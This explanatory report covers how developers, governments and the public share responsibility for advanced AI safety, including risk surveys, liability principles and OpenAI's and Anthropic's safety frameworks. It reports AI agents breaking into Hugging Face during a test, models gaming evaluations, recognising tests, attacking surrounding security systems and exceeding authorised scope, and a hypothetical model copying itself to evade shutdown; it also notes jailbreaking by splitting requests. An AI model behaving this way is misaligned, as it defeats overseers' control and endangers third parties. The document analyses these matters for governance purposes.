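# How AI developers, governments and the public each help make advanced AI safe

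## The risk and the three parties that can act on it

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through how people use them or through the systems' own behaviour. Three parties can do this work for the most capable systems. A handful of companies build the systems and decide how to test and release them. Governments can force those companies to follow rules. The public can vote, quit, sue, boycott and campaign. The question of who should do what reached a much wider audience in September 2026, when researchers at Anthropic, one of the leading companies, warned that people could lose control of the technology, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Weeks earlier, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into the company Hugging Face during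 a test at OpenAI.

### What the terms mean

The systems at issue are general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by over 100 experts, defines this as AI that can perform many kinds of task instead of one specialised function. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains it.

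Developers train a general-purpose model rather than writing it line by line like an ordinary program. They run huge amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units when the output is wrong. These strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of frontier developers small. Because nobody wrote the model's behaviour, nobody can simply look it up, and new abilities sometimes emerge that the developer did not predict.

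Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths or the loss of critical infrastructure. A cyberattack that leaves a country without electricity for weeks would be an example. There is no agreed threshold, and each law sets its own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) set it at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the Scripps News report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group, gave the example of a system far smarter than today's tricking a person into building and releasing a deadly virus.

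Advanced AI could cause harm through misuse or loss of control. Misuse is when a person uses a system to do harm, such as a novice growing a pathogen with a model's help. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out this kind of help. Loss of control is when AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. One example would be a system that copied itself onto outside computers and kept running after its developer tried to shut it down. The same ability can add to both risks, because a system skilled at designing viruses is dangerous if a terrorist uses it or if it pursues a goal nobody intended.

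### How seriously researchers take the risk

Bengio and colleagues judge that current systems lack the capabilities that loss of control would require, but are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. The evidence they reviewed dates from before December 2025, so their judgement predates the Hugging Face breach and this year's models. Their judgement also relies on testing, and they report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

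The longest-running source of numerical estimates is a survey that the research project AI Impacts has repeated since 2016. The latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, covers people who had published at leading AI venues. They answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

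The answers varied widely around the median, with the middle half running from 1% to 25%, as the commentator Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. The question also had no time limit. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% *within a decade*, which is a much stronger claim than a similar figure with no time limit.

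Other well-known figures share Hubinger's concern. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, signed by AI experts and public figures, called for treating extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case*.

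Saeri and colleagues asked about less severe harm over a shorter period. In late 2025 they ran a three-round Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5%. The study's scale also counts a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which a single severe hurricane can cost, so an outcome can qualify without mass death. Saeri and colleagues caution that the different thresholds might not be equivalent, and that the percentages summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies.

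Some researchers think the AI Impacts survey is skewed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey because, as he told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that respondents were asked differently worded questions about extinction-like outcomes and that their answers were similar. This addresses the phrasing of any one question, but not the absence of people like Dietterich, who read the questions and declined to answer. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but a comparison of groups can't fully show whether sceptics within each group stayed out.

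The scenarios also have critics. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and that predictions of extinction are not. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, stressed that making a working virus requires getting the sequence, the temperature and the order of steps right, and that one mistake ruins the result. Having a lethal design is therefore far from having a lethal virus. Xing's objection is strongest against scenarios in which software does everything, and weaker against those in which a model assists people who already have a laboratory. Khlaaf's objection is hard to answer for predictions of extinction, but it is weaker against narrower claims, since a developer can test whether a model helps a novice through a particular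 laboratory procedure.

Others accept the danger but expect it late, or rank it below other worries. The AI Impacts respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. The later date would leave decades to prepare, but the earlier one has moved from 2061 to 2042 over four rounds of the survey. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher could still put the chance of disaster at 10% while worrying more about fake videos.

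Concern about the risk also doesn't produce agreement on policy. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% favoured faster global development, 34% slower and 29% the current pace, although 72% wanted more safety research. Those answers are nearly two years old. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer poll by the news site Cybernews, which surveyed only 103 researchers in early October 2026. Close to 40% of them wanted to slow the most advanced systems. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll of the American public in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of that outcome.

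### What each party holds

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and have direct control over them. They know what went into a model, how it did in tests and what they plan to build next, though they don't fully understand its inner workings. They can halt a training run or switch off a model on their own servers without anyone's permission. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

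A government can legally require a company to hand over documents, fine it, ban its product or shut its facility. It can also bind all the competitors in its territory at once, including those that object. But governments usually lack information and technical staff, and their orders are much harder to enforce abroad. As of early 2026, most risk management in the AI industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

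The public can give or withhold consent. Voters choose the people who write the laws. Frontier developers depend on scarce specialists, who can leave. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, and they can stop paying for it or trusting it. The public's power works slowly, and much of it works by influencing developers or governments.

Public pressure is most effective when people organise, often through civil society. Here the term means organisations and groups independent of both state and business, such as charities, unions, faith groups, campaigns and independent research bodies, but others define it differently. *AI Governance* (2025), a study by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, also excludes business but includes individuals, such as a lone whistleblower. It notes that other writers count only organisations. Bengio and colleagues list NASSCOM, the trade association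 of India's technology industry, among their civil society reviewers. So a claim that "civil society took part" in a decision may mean that campaigners took part, or that an industry lobby did.

Renaissance Numérique also says that such groups have many ways to influence a public decision when the agenda is being set, few once an institution is voting, and more again when it reviews the results. In the think tank's example, Amnesty International and the group AI Forensics published an investigation of TikTok's recommendations in November 2023, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. The timing is consistent with the investigation having influenced the Commission, but doesn't prove that it did.

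### One model release, from training to use

Suppose a company starts training a model that will be very good at virology, though nobody knows this yet.

While the company plans and trains the model, it knows the cost, the data and roughly how capable the model should be in general, but not how capable it will be in virology. It can cancel the run at any time. The government may see an application for a data centre and any notice the law requires, and it can set conditions, such as protecting the weights from theft. Among the public, only the company's own staff know what is in training. Others see an investment announcement, and residents can oppose the data centre.

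Next, a tester finds that the model corrects mistakes in a procedure for growing a dangerous virus. At this point the company has its greatest lead in knowledge over the government and the public, and the most freedom to act. It can add safeguards, retrain the model, restrict it to vetted users or shelve it. But it can't be sure what the result means, because performance in tests does not reliably predict what happens in use. The government learns of the finding only if it has its own testers inside the company or a law requires disclosure, and it can stop the release only if a law lets it. The public learns of the finding only if an employee speaks out. The Hugging Face breach showed that harm is already possible at this stage.

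When a company releases a model, it chooses who holds the weights. If it keeps them on its own servers, it can watch for abuse, block users and withdraw the model later. If it publishes them, users can remove the safeguards more easily and nobody can recall the copies, so release is the last point at which any party can keep the model out of circulation. A government can require a safety report before the launch. Independent researchers get their first chance to test the model at release, and customers can decide whether to buy it.

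After a model has been in use for months, some people have learned to get round its safeguards by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps. Others have given it new tools and more computing time, so it can do things it could not do in the tests. If the company hosts the model, it can see the conversations and repair the safeguards, but it can't see what happens in somebody's laboratory. Hospitals, police and journalists may be the first to find out. The government can investigate and order the model withdrawn from the country's market, victims can sue, and voters can ask why no one acted sooner.

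Over the life of this model, more people learn about the danger as fewer ways to prevent it remain. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. The developer faces a milder version because it sees the test results first. Other people can learn of the danger while the model is still on the company's servers if laws require disclosure, outsiders test the model or employees speak up.

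## Who should answer for the risk: competing views

Lawyers, economists and philosophers have several principles for deciding who should answer for a harm, and in simple cases they lead to the same answer. A factory that dumps poison in a river, for example, created the risk, profited from it and could have prevented it cheaply. With advanced AI, each of these may be true of a different party.

### Four principles and one attack

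Suppose the developer of the virology model has released it, and a biotechnology company has built it into an assistant that plans experiments and orders materials. An attacker bypasses the safeguards and uses the assistant to grow a virus, which kills thousands of people. No law required anyone to test the model for this ability.

One principle is that whoever created the risk should answer for it. The attacker plainly did, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal study of AI agents and crime, raises the option of making it an offence in itself to break through a model's safeguards. But the developer also created a risk, because the attacker might have failed without its model. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) describes a test from the legal scholar George Fletcher, under which people should pay for harm, even if they weren't careless, when they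 expose others to far more danger than those others pose to them. The test would not cover two drivers on the same road, who endanger each other about equally, but it might cover the developer, because the people who died from the virus had done nothing to endanger it.

Another option is to charge whoever profits. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats catastrophic risk as an externality, which is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, and notes that a company can gain from releasing a model that serves both honest and malicious users. Here the developer, the biotechnology company and their investors all made money, so they would all pay. But a university that gave the same model away would owe nothing, even though it created at least as much risk.

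Economists often look for the least-cost avoider. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier developers, defines this as the actor who can reduce losses most cost-efficiently. The developer is a good candidate because fixing one model can guard against misuse by every user at once. Saeri and colleagues argue that users and the businesses that deploy a model would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. But if an attacker used a model to plan an attack with synthetic DNA, the company selling the DNA might have been able to stop it at lower cost by checking the order, even though it had nothing to do with the model.

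Finally, responsibility could go to whoever had the authority to decide for the victims, who never agreed to the risk. A government claims the right to set limits on people's behalf, so it would answer for letting an untested model onto the market. Companies also make decisions for others. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes a developer's decision to release a model from an organisation's decision to let it take a particular action. Wang, who also promotes a method for approving and recording such actions, gives the organisation the last word on them because it knows the context and bears the consequences. Wang accepts strong developer controls on dangerous capabilities. This reasoning works well for a bad purchase or a leaked file, but it is weaker when a virus escapes, because strangers bear most of the consequences.

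The developer carries some responsibility under all four principles, which differ on whether the attacker, the investors, the DNA seller or the state shares it. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated each group's responsibility for each type of risk from 1 to 5. The median was typically 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI and for governments, regulators and standards bodies, and 2 or 3 for people affected by AI who may not use it themselves. The study defined responsibility as a mix of the obligation to act, the ability to act and the causal contribution to the harm. Experts gave one rating for all three, so the ratings don't show which principle they had in mind.

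### Four positions on who should be in charge

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, wants AI companies to do most of the safety work themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that he argued at a conference for getting the engineering right inside the companies, with independent evaluators asking questions as financial auditors do. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train their models on, so it would lose business if they slowed down. But developers know their models best and can fix a problem without waiting for a law.

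*Radical Optionality*, an essay that favours a larger role for the state, describes the related view that competition will reward safe products. Rosenbacke and colleagues give a reason it could. A hospital can only use AI as fast as it can defend its decisions to patients, so a developer that can show who checked its model should win customers. They add that this happens only if buyers ask who checked it. Competition also works better for harms that fall on the buyers. The people who died from the virus weren't customers of anyone involved, so they couldn't press for safety by refusing to buy.

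*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the state should lead because governments have an international legal obligation to regulate AI. It relies partly on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which holds that when a danger could be catastrophic but its probability is unknown, a government can act against the worst case without conclusive evidence. The principle seems to fit AI, since researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction vary so widely. Governments also have a practical reason to start early, since, as *Radical Optionality* points out, they would need years to build institutions that could oversee the most powerful systems.

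But a government may depend on the companies it is supposed to control. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, argue that public institutions struggle to attract AI specialists because private companies have so much money and move so fast. Governments then rely on consultants, or on the AI companies themselves, at every stage of policymaking. They also want economic growth, which makes it harder to refuse a company that promises efficiency in return for light regulation.

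Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, both then at the campaign group Control AI, propose in *Taking control* (2023) that a company should have to show that the risk of extinction is acceptably low before it trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power. This reverses the burden of proof in the voluntary policies of the time, which let development continue until tests showed that a model was dangerous. The difference matters most when the danger is unknown, for example if no one has tested the virology model or the tests are inconclusive. A voluntary policy then lets the developer carry on, while Miotti and Wasil's rule makes it stop. They compare their proposal with nuclear safety, and argue that waiting for proof of danger makes no sense if the danger is extinction.

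Miotti and Wasil write that no one has a complete list of dangerous scenarios or reliable tests for them, and that no developer has safeguards that provably remove a dangerous capability. If so, no developer could meet this standard, and it would amount to a ban for now. They would probably accept that, since they also want a worldwide cap on computing power, with a single international institution doing any research above it. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

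Supporters of public consent would give that decision to everyone. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI taskforce, wrote in 2023 that it felt deeply wrong for a few private companies to make decisions that could affect every life on Earth without democratic oversight. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Privitera wrote that year that unelected technology leaders shouldn't decide whether or how such AI gets built. Miotti and Wasil quote both. The strictest version is that nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public has agreed to it. The argument is that nobody could opt out of a world with superintelligence, so its developers need the public's consent, much as a surgeon needs a patient's consent even when confident that an operation will help.

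Consent is harder to define for billions of people than for one patient. A vote in the United States couldn't establish the consent of people in Kenya, and no existing body could hold a worldwide vote. Hogarth, Bengio and Privitera object to decisions made without democratic control, and an elected government could address that objection through ordinary regulation of companies. Requiring consent goes further, because it could block a project that the government supports.

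### Proposals for dividing the work

These positions are about who should be in charge. Other proposals are meant to give every party a role that suits it.

Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, a study from the research organisation RAND, start from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time. They reviewed the literature, interviewed people in business and civil society, and observed five tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. From this they drew up three roles for organisations outside government:

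- **Managing risks in development and use.** Frontier developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk work would have a separate risk team, a formal route for raising concerns, and a written safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Smaller businesses could start with a named executive, a list of the AI they use and a way for a person to override it.
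- **Rewarding safety.** Large buyers, investors, insurers and industry groups would include safety criteria in their contracts and checks.
- **Keeping society stable.** Employers, unions, charities and community groups would prepare for job losses and other shocks, and give people credible information.

Interviews and exercises can show which of these jobs people consider feasible, but not how much the jobs would reduce the risk. *Beyond Regulation*, a commentary on the study, accepts that governments move too slowly but objects that the recommendations rely too heavily on voluntary measures and on the businesses that use AI. In the virus attack, for example, the biotechnology company could have kept a list of its AI tools and appointed an executive to oversee them, and still not have known that the model was good at virology.

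Two frameworks from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, assign work to governments as well. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) gives national governments the main responsibility for leading and regulating, and gives companies duties according to their place in the supply chain. A developer would build safety into the design, and a company applying the model would assess the risks of its particular use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) bases each party's duties on its actual control over models and their uses, the information it has and its capacity to respond. AI companies including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent contributed to both frameworks, and so helped to write their own duties.

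Dividing responsibility by actual control makes sense when a developer keeps its model on its own servers. But a developer that publishes the weights gives up most of its control, so on a simple reading it would bear less responsibility. The World Internet Conference's 2026 framework partly addresses this problem by suggesting that developers release open models in phases, depending on the models' capabilities and the risk of misuse. Most governments are not yet ready to apply the framework. Of the 24 countries it assesses, only about a third have fairly stable arrangements for deciding what AI agents may do, who is responsible for them and how to trace their actions.

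The proposals ask very different things of the public:

| Proposal | Who carries the main burden | What it asks of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Cibralic and colleagues | Companies, large buyers, investors and insurers | Unions, charities and community groups help people through change and inform them |
| World Internet Conference, 2025 | National governments | Act as "value guardians": give feedback, join discussions and monitor policy |
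| World Internet Conference, 2026 | Whoever has control, information and capacity | Report risks and actual harm, and take part in oversight |
| Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro | Civil society and the regulators allied with it | Organise as a counterweight to companies and states, with independent funding |
| Public consent | Developers, who must wait | Decide whether superintelligence should exist |

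Reporting is the easiest of these to organise, but it only works for dangers that people can see. A user might notice that an assistant gives bad medical advice, but people outside the developer and the biotechnology company would have had little chance of noticing the virology problem before the attack.

### Can everyone be responsible?

Dividing the work among so many parties could leave nobody answerable when it fails. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of AI in safety-critical systems, calls this the "problem of many hands", a term it credits to Thompson. When many people contribute to a decision in a complex organisation, it can be difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) shows how this happens in machine learning. A group of developers may train many versions of a model and keep whichever does best on a measure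 they have chosen. If that measure is average accuracy, they could produce a model with a dangerous skill that none of them decided to give it.

AI agents make responsibility even harder to assign. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that it could become "so diffuse as to lose its bite", especially if an agent causes harm and nobody can find its owner. The paper suggests that the law could then penalise the agent itself. That might help victims if the agent controlled money, but it would do little to make the people who built it more careful.

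*What's my role?* proposes a model that sets out each role's responsibilities before anything goes wrong, so that after an accident investigators can ask who failed to do their own job. Under an approach in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a court could hold the whole company responsible by treating its poor testing and weak safety culture as recklessness, even if no single employee foresaw the harm. This would require changes to the law. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for each consequential decision, and a record made beforehand of who objected and why. They recognise that this could produce scapegoats, and say that reviewers should judge whether the person handled the evidence and warnings properly rather than whether the decision turned out well.

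These replies work best inside one organisation, where a chief executive can assign roles to employees. A developer can't assign roles to a DNA seller or a cloud provider that it has no contract with. Only a government can assign roles to everyone, so the problem of many hands is also an argument for giving the state a large part.

Asking citizens to act can also excuse those with more power. For example, a developer that released an untested model might say that voters should have demanded tests, which would be a poor defence. One expert consulted by Saeri and colleagues said that affected people lack the leverage to reduce the risk, and that giving them responsibility "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". Another compared the situation to social media, where individuals share false information but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

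The best reply is that the public can press others to do their duty without taking over that duty. A tenant who complains about a broken fire alarm doesn't become responsible for fixing it. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro think this pressure is necessary because governments depend on AI companies. But the public can be heard without having power over what governments do. Before the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, two public consultations drew more than 11,000 contributions, and the American and British governments still refused to sign the summit's final declaration.

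The public's power may also shrink. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that ordinary people have influence partly because economies and states need their work and consent. If AI replaces much of that work, strikes, boycotts and perhaps votes could matter less. The public would then lose influence as AI systems became more powerful and dangerous.

### Who can say no?

A party can have a duty to prevent a disaster but no way to do it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask who can stop a system. They define control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, and they add that this person must have something to lose by failing to act. A tester who can only publish a warning doesn't have control in this sense, and neither does an executive who could halt a release but never hears about the test results.

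By this definition, almost nobody outside a developer has control today. Independent evaluators can examine systems and issue warnings, and investors can sell their shares. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that outsiders can't stop anything at the majority of developers. This claim is too strong if "outsiders" includes governments, which can order a product off their own market where the law allows.

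Even people inside an AI company may notice a problem too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May, but they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. They presumably had the authority to intervene, or could have reached someone who did, but they didn't yet know they needed to.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures:

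- **A named person for every consequential decision.** This includes the standing instructions that AI agents carry out.
- **A supervisor inside each developer with the power to stop certain actions.** These would be training above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting agents act outside a closed test environment. All participating developers would pay into a common fund, so that none of them directly paid the people checking it.
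- **Two published times for each new generation of AI.** One is how long the system took to build and the other is how long an independent team took to check it. Developers would also say in advance which checks they must finish before moving on.

Under the proposal, a developer would first publish who holds each power and its two times, which it could do next week without anyone's permission. It would then sign a contract giving an outside supervisor the power to stop it, and eventually a law would make the arrangement compulsory. Publishing this information is easy because it doesn't bind anyone to stop. The contract would, but a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw from it or move the work to another country.

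Legal powers can also go unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023 after the Swiss regulator had expressed concerns for years without using its strongest powers. They also concede that once a model's weights are public, there is no company for a supervisor to work inside, and that a named person can't shut down a system that resists or acts too fast. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, so they have an interest in its adoption.

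Under this plan, citizens would see a summary of each decision, including who made it, whether anyone challenged it and what happened afterwards, but they would have no power to stop anything. If someone at the developer had warned about the virology model and a manager had released it anyway, the manager's name would be in the summary.

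## What AI developers decide inside the company

Developers use safety frameworks to decide whether to train and release a frontier model. These are published rules on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company writes and applies its own framework and can change it, so the protection a framework offers depends on who inside the company can stop a model's training or release, and on whether they do so when stopping is expensive.

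### From a dangerous capability to a decision

The procedure is easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Suppose that OpenAI had trained the virology model described earlier.

Before the model existed, OpenAI would have drawn up a list of capabilities to watch. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability that isn't on the list has no threshold, however good a model becomes at it. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria.

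OpenAI then sets two capability thresholds for each area, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. It is Critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can do all the work itself when connected to laboratory equipment. The virology model corrects mistakes in a procedure for growing a dangerous virus, so it would probably be High. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

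To find out what an attacker could get from a model, OpenAI staff test a version that rarely refuses requests. They begin with automated tests and can add expert probing or laboratory studies. The company treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, judges from the results whether the model has crossed a threshold.

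If it has, staff write a second report, which works much like a safety case. They list the ways the harm could happen, match safeguards to each, and give evidence that the safeguards work. For the virology model, they might claim that an attacker can't get help because the model refuses, that monitors would catch the attacker in time, or that only trustworthy laboratories have access. Each claim needs different evidence. Experts could test the refusals by trying to break them, while a claim about access would need proof that a banned user can't open another account. If a model might cause harm without a malicious user, staff make separate claims, for example that the model can't reach anything it could damage.

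AI developers have to decide how much evidence they need that their safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified", partly because OpenAI mostly didn't state how confident it had to be in its safeguards.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. The board can reverse that decision. OpenAI then publishes its test results and reasons, leaving out details it thinks it must withhold to protect safety or its intellectual property.

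Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar procedure but gives a larger formal role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | Staff write reports and the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | Internal experts write a Risk Report and other staff criticise it |
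| Make the decision | Chief executive or a person the chief executive names | Chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff |
| Check the decision | A board committee can review it and the board can reverse it | The board and the Trust receive it, and must approve the report if the case relies heavily on comparison with rivals' risks |
| Change the framework | Chief executive, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | Board, after consulting the Trust |

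At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who assess the risk work for the people who make the decisions. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can choose not to reappoint them. Anthropic tries to make bad decisions harder to hide by showing the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees.

### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its own in December. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its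 risks below that level.

The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own limits. Nicolas Miailhe of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect wrote in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that nine of the twelve leading AI companies had thresholds by September 2026, but that there was still no common benchmark. He also accused the companies of changing their limits for fear of losing their competitive edge. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have based regulation on the companies' frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

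Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the same month as the Seoul summit. The framework sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before the model's general release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. It also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped a similar category, persuasion.

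Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026. It sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for new ones, for AI that could carry out sabotage from a position of trust, and for AI that automates research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry would require a strong argument that even well-funded attackers couldn't reliably get round the safeguards or steal the model.

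The threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to define a danger in advance. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because of automation. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). In July, Anthropic clarified that this test isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down equally, because the overall trend might then continue without accelerating. So the company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research and still be below the threshold.

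### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

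OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

This fell short of the complete halt that the framework seemed to require. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said that if a model reached Critical, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. It also expected to update the framework before any model got there. But it hadn't finished the update when it published its warning about Astra, and it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

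Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on when Astra became Critical. OpenAI only designated it Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), which also described the safeguards the company considered sufficient. On that timing, it never had an officially Critical model without safeguards. But OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on capability, so a more cautious company would have assumed in early August that Astra was Critical and stopped. A rule that applies only after a formal designation gives a developer a reason to delay it.

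The evidence that Astra was dangerous was strong. It scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, staff built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

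The evidence for the safeguards is harder to interpret. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore needs other safeguards, such as automated filters, to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse. Staff also gave both models very hard tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

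OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. It initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people working on defence. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that ordinary users got a more restricted version, whose safeguards could mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The framework led OpenAI to delay parts of the project and restrict the release, but not to withhold the model.

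OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but at the end of September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for improving in this respect, so a developer can't assume that good behaviour in one version will carry over to the next. The case is also the clearest example in 2026 of a developer withholding a finished model from the public over a safety finding, although OpenAI could still release it later.

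### What the companies paused

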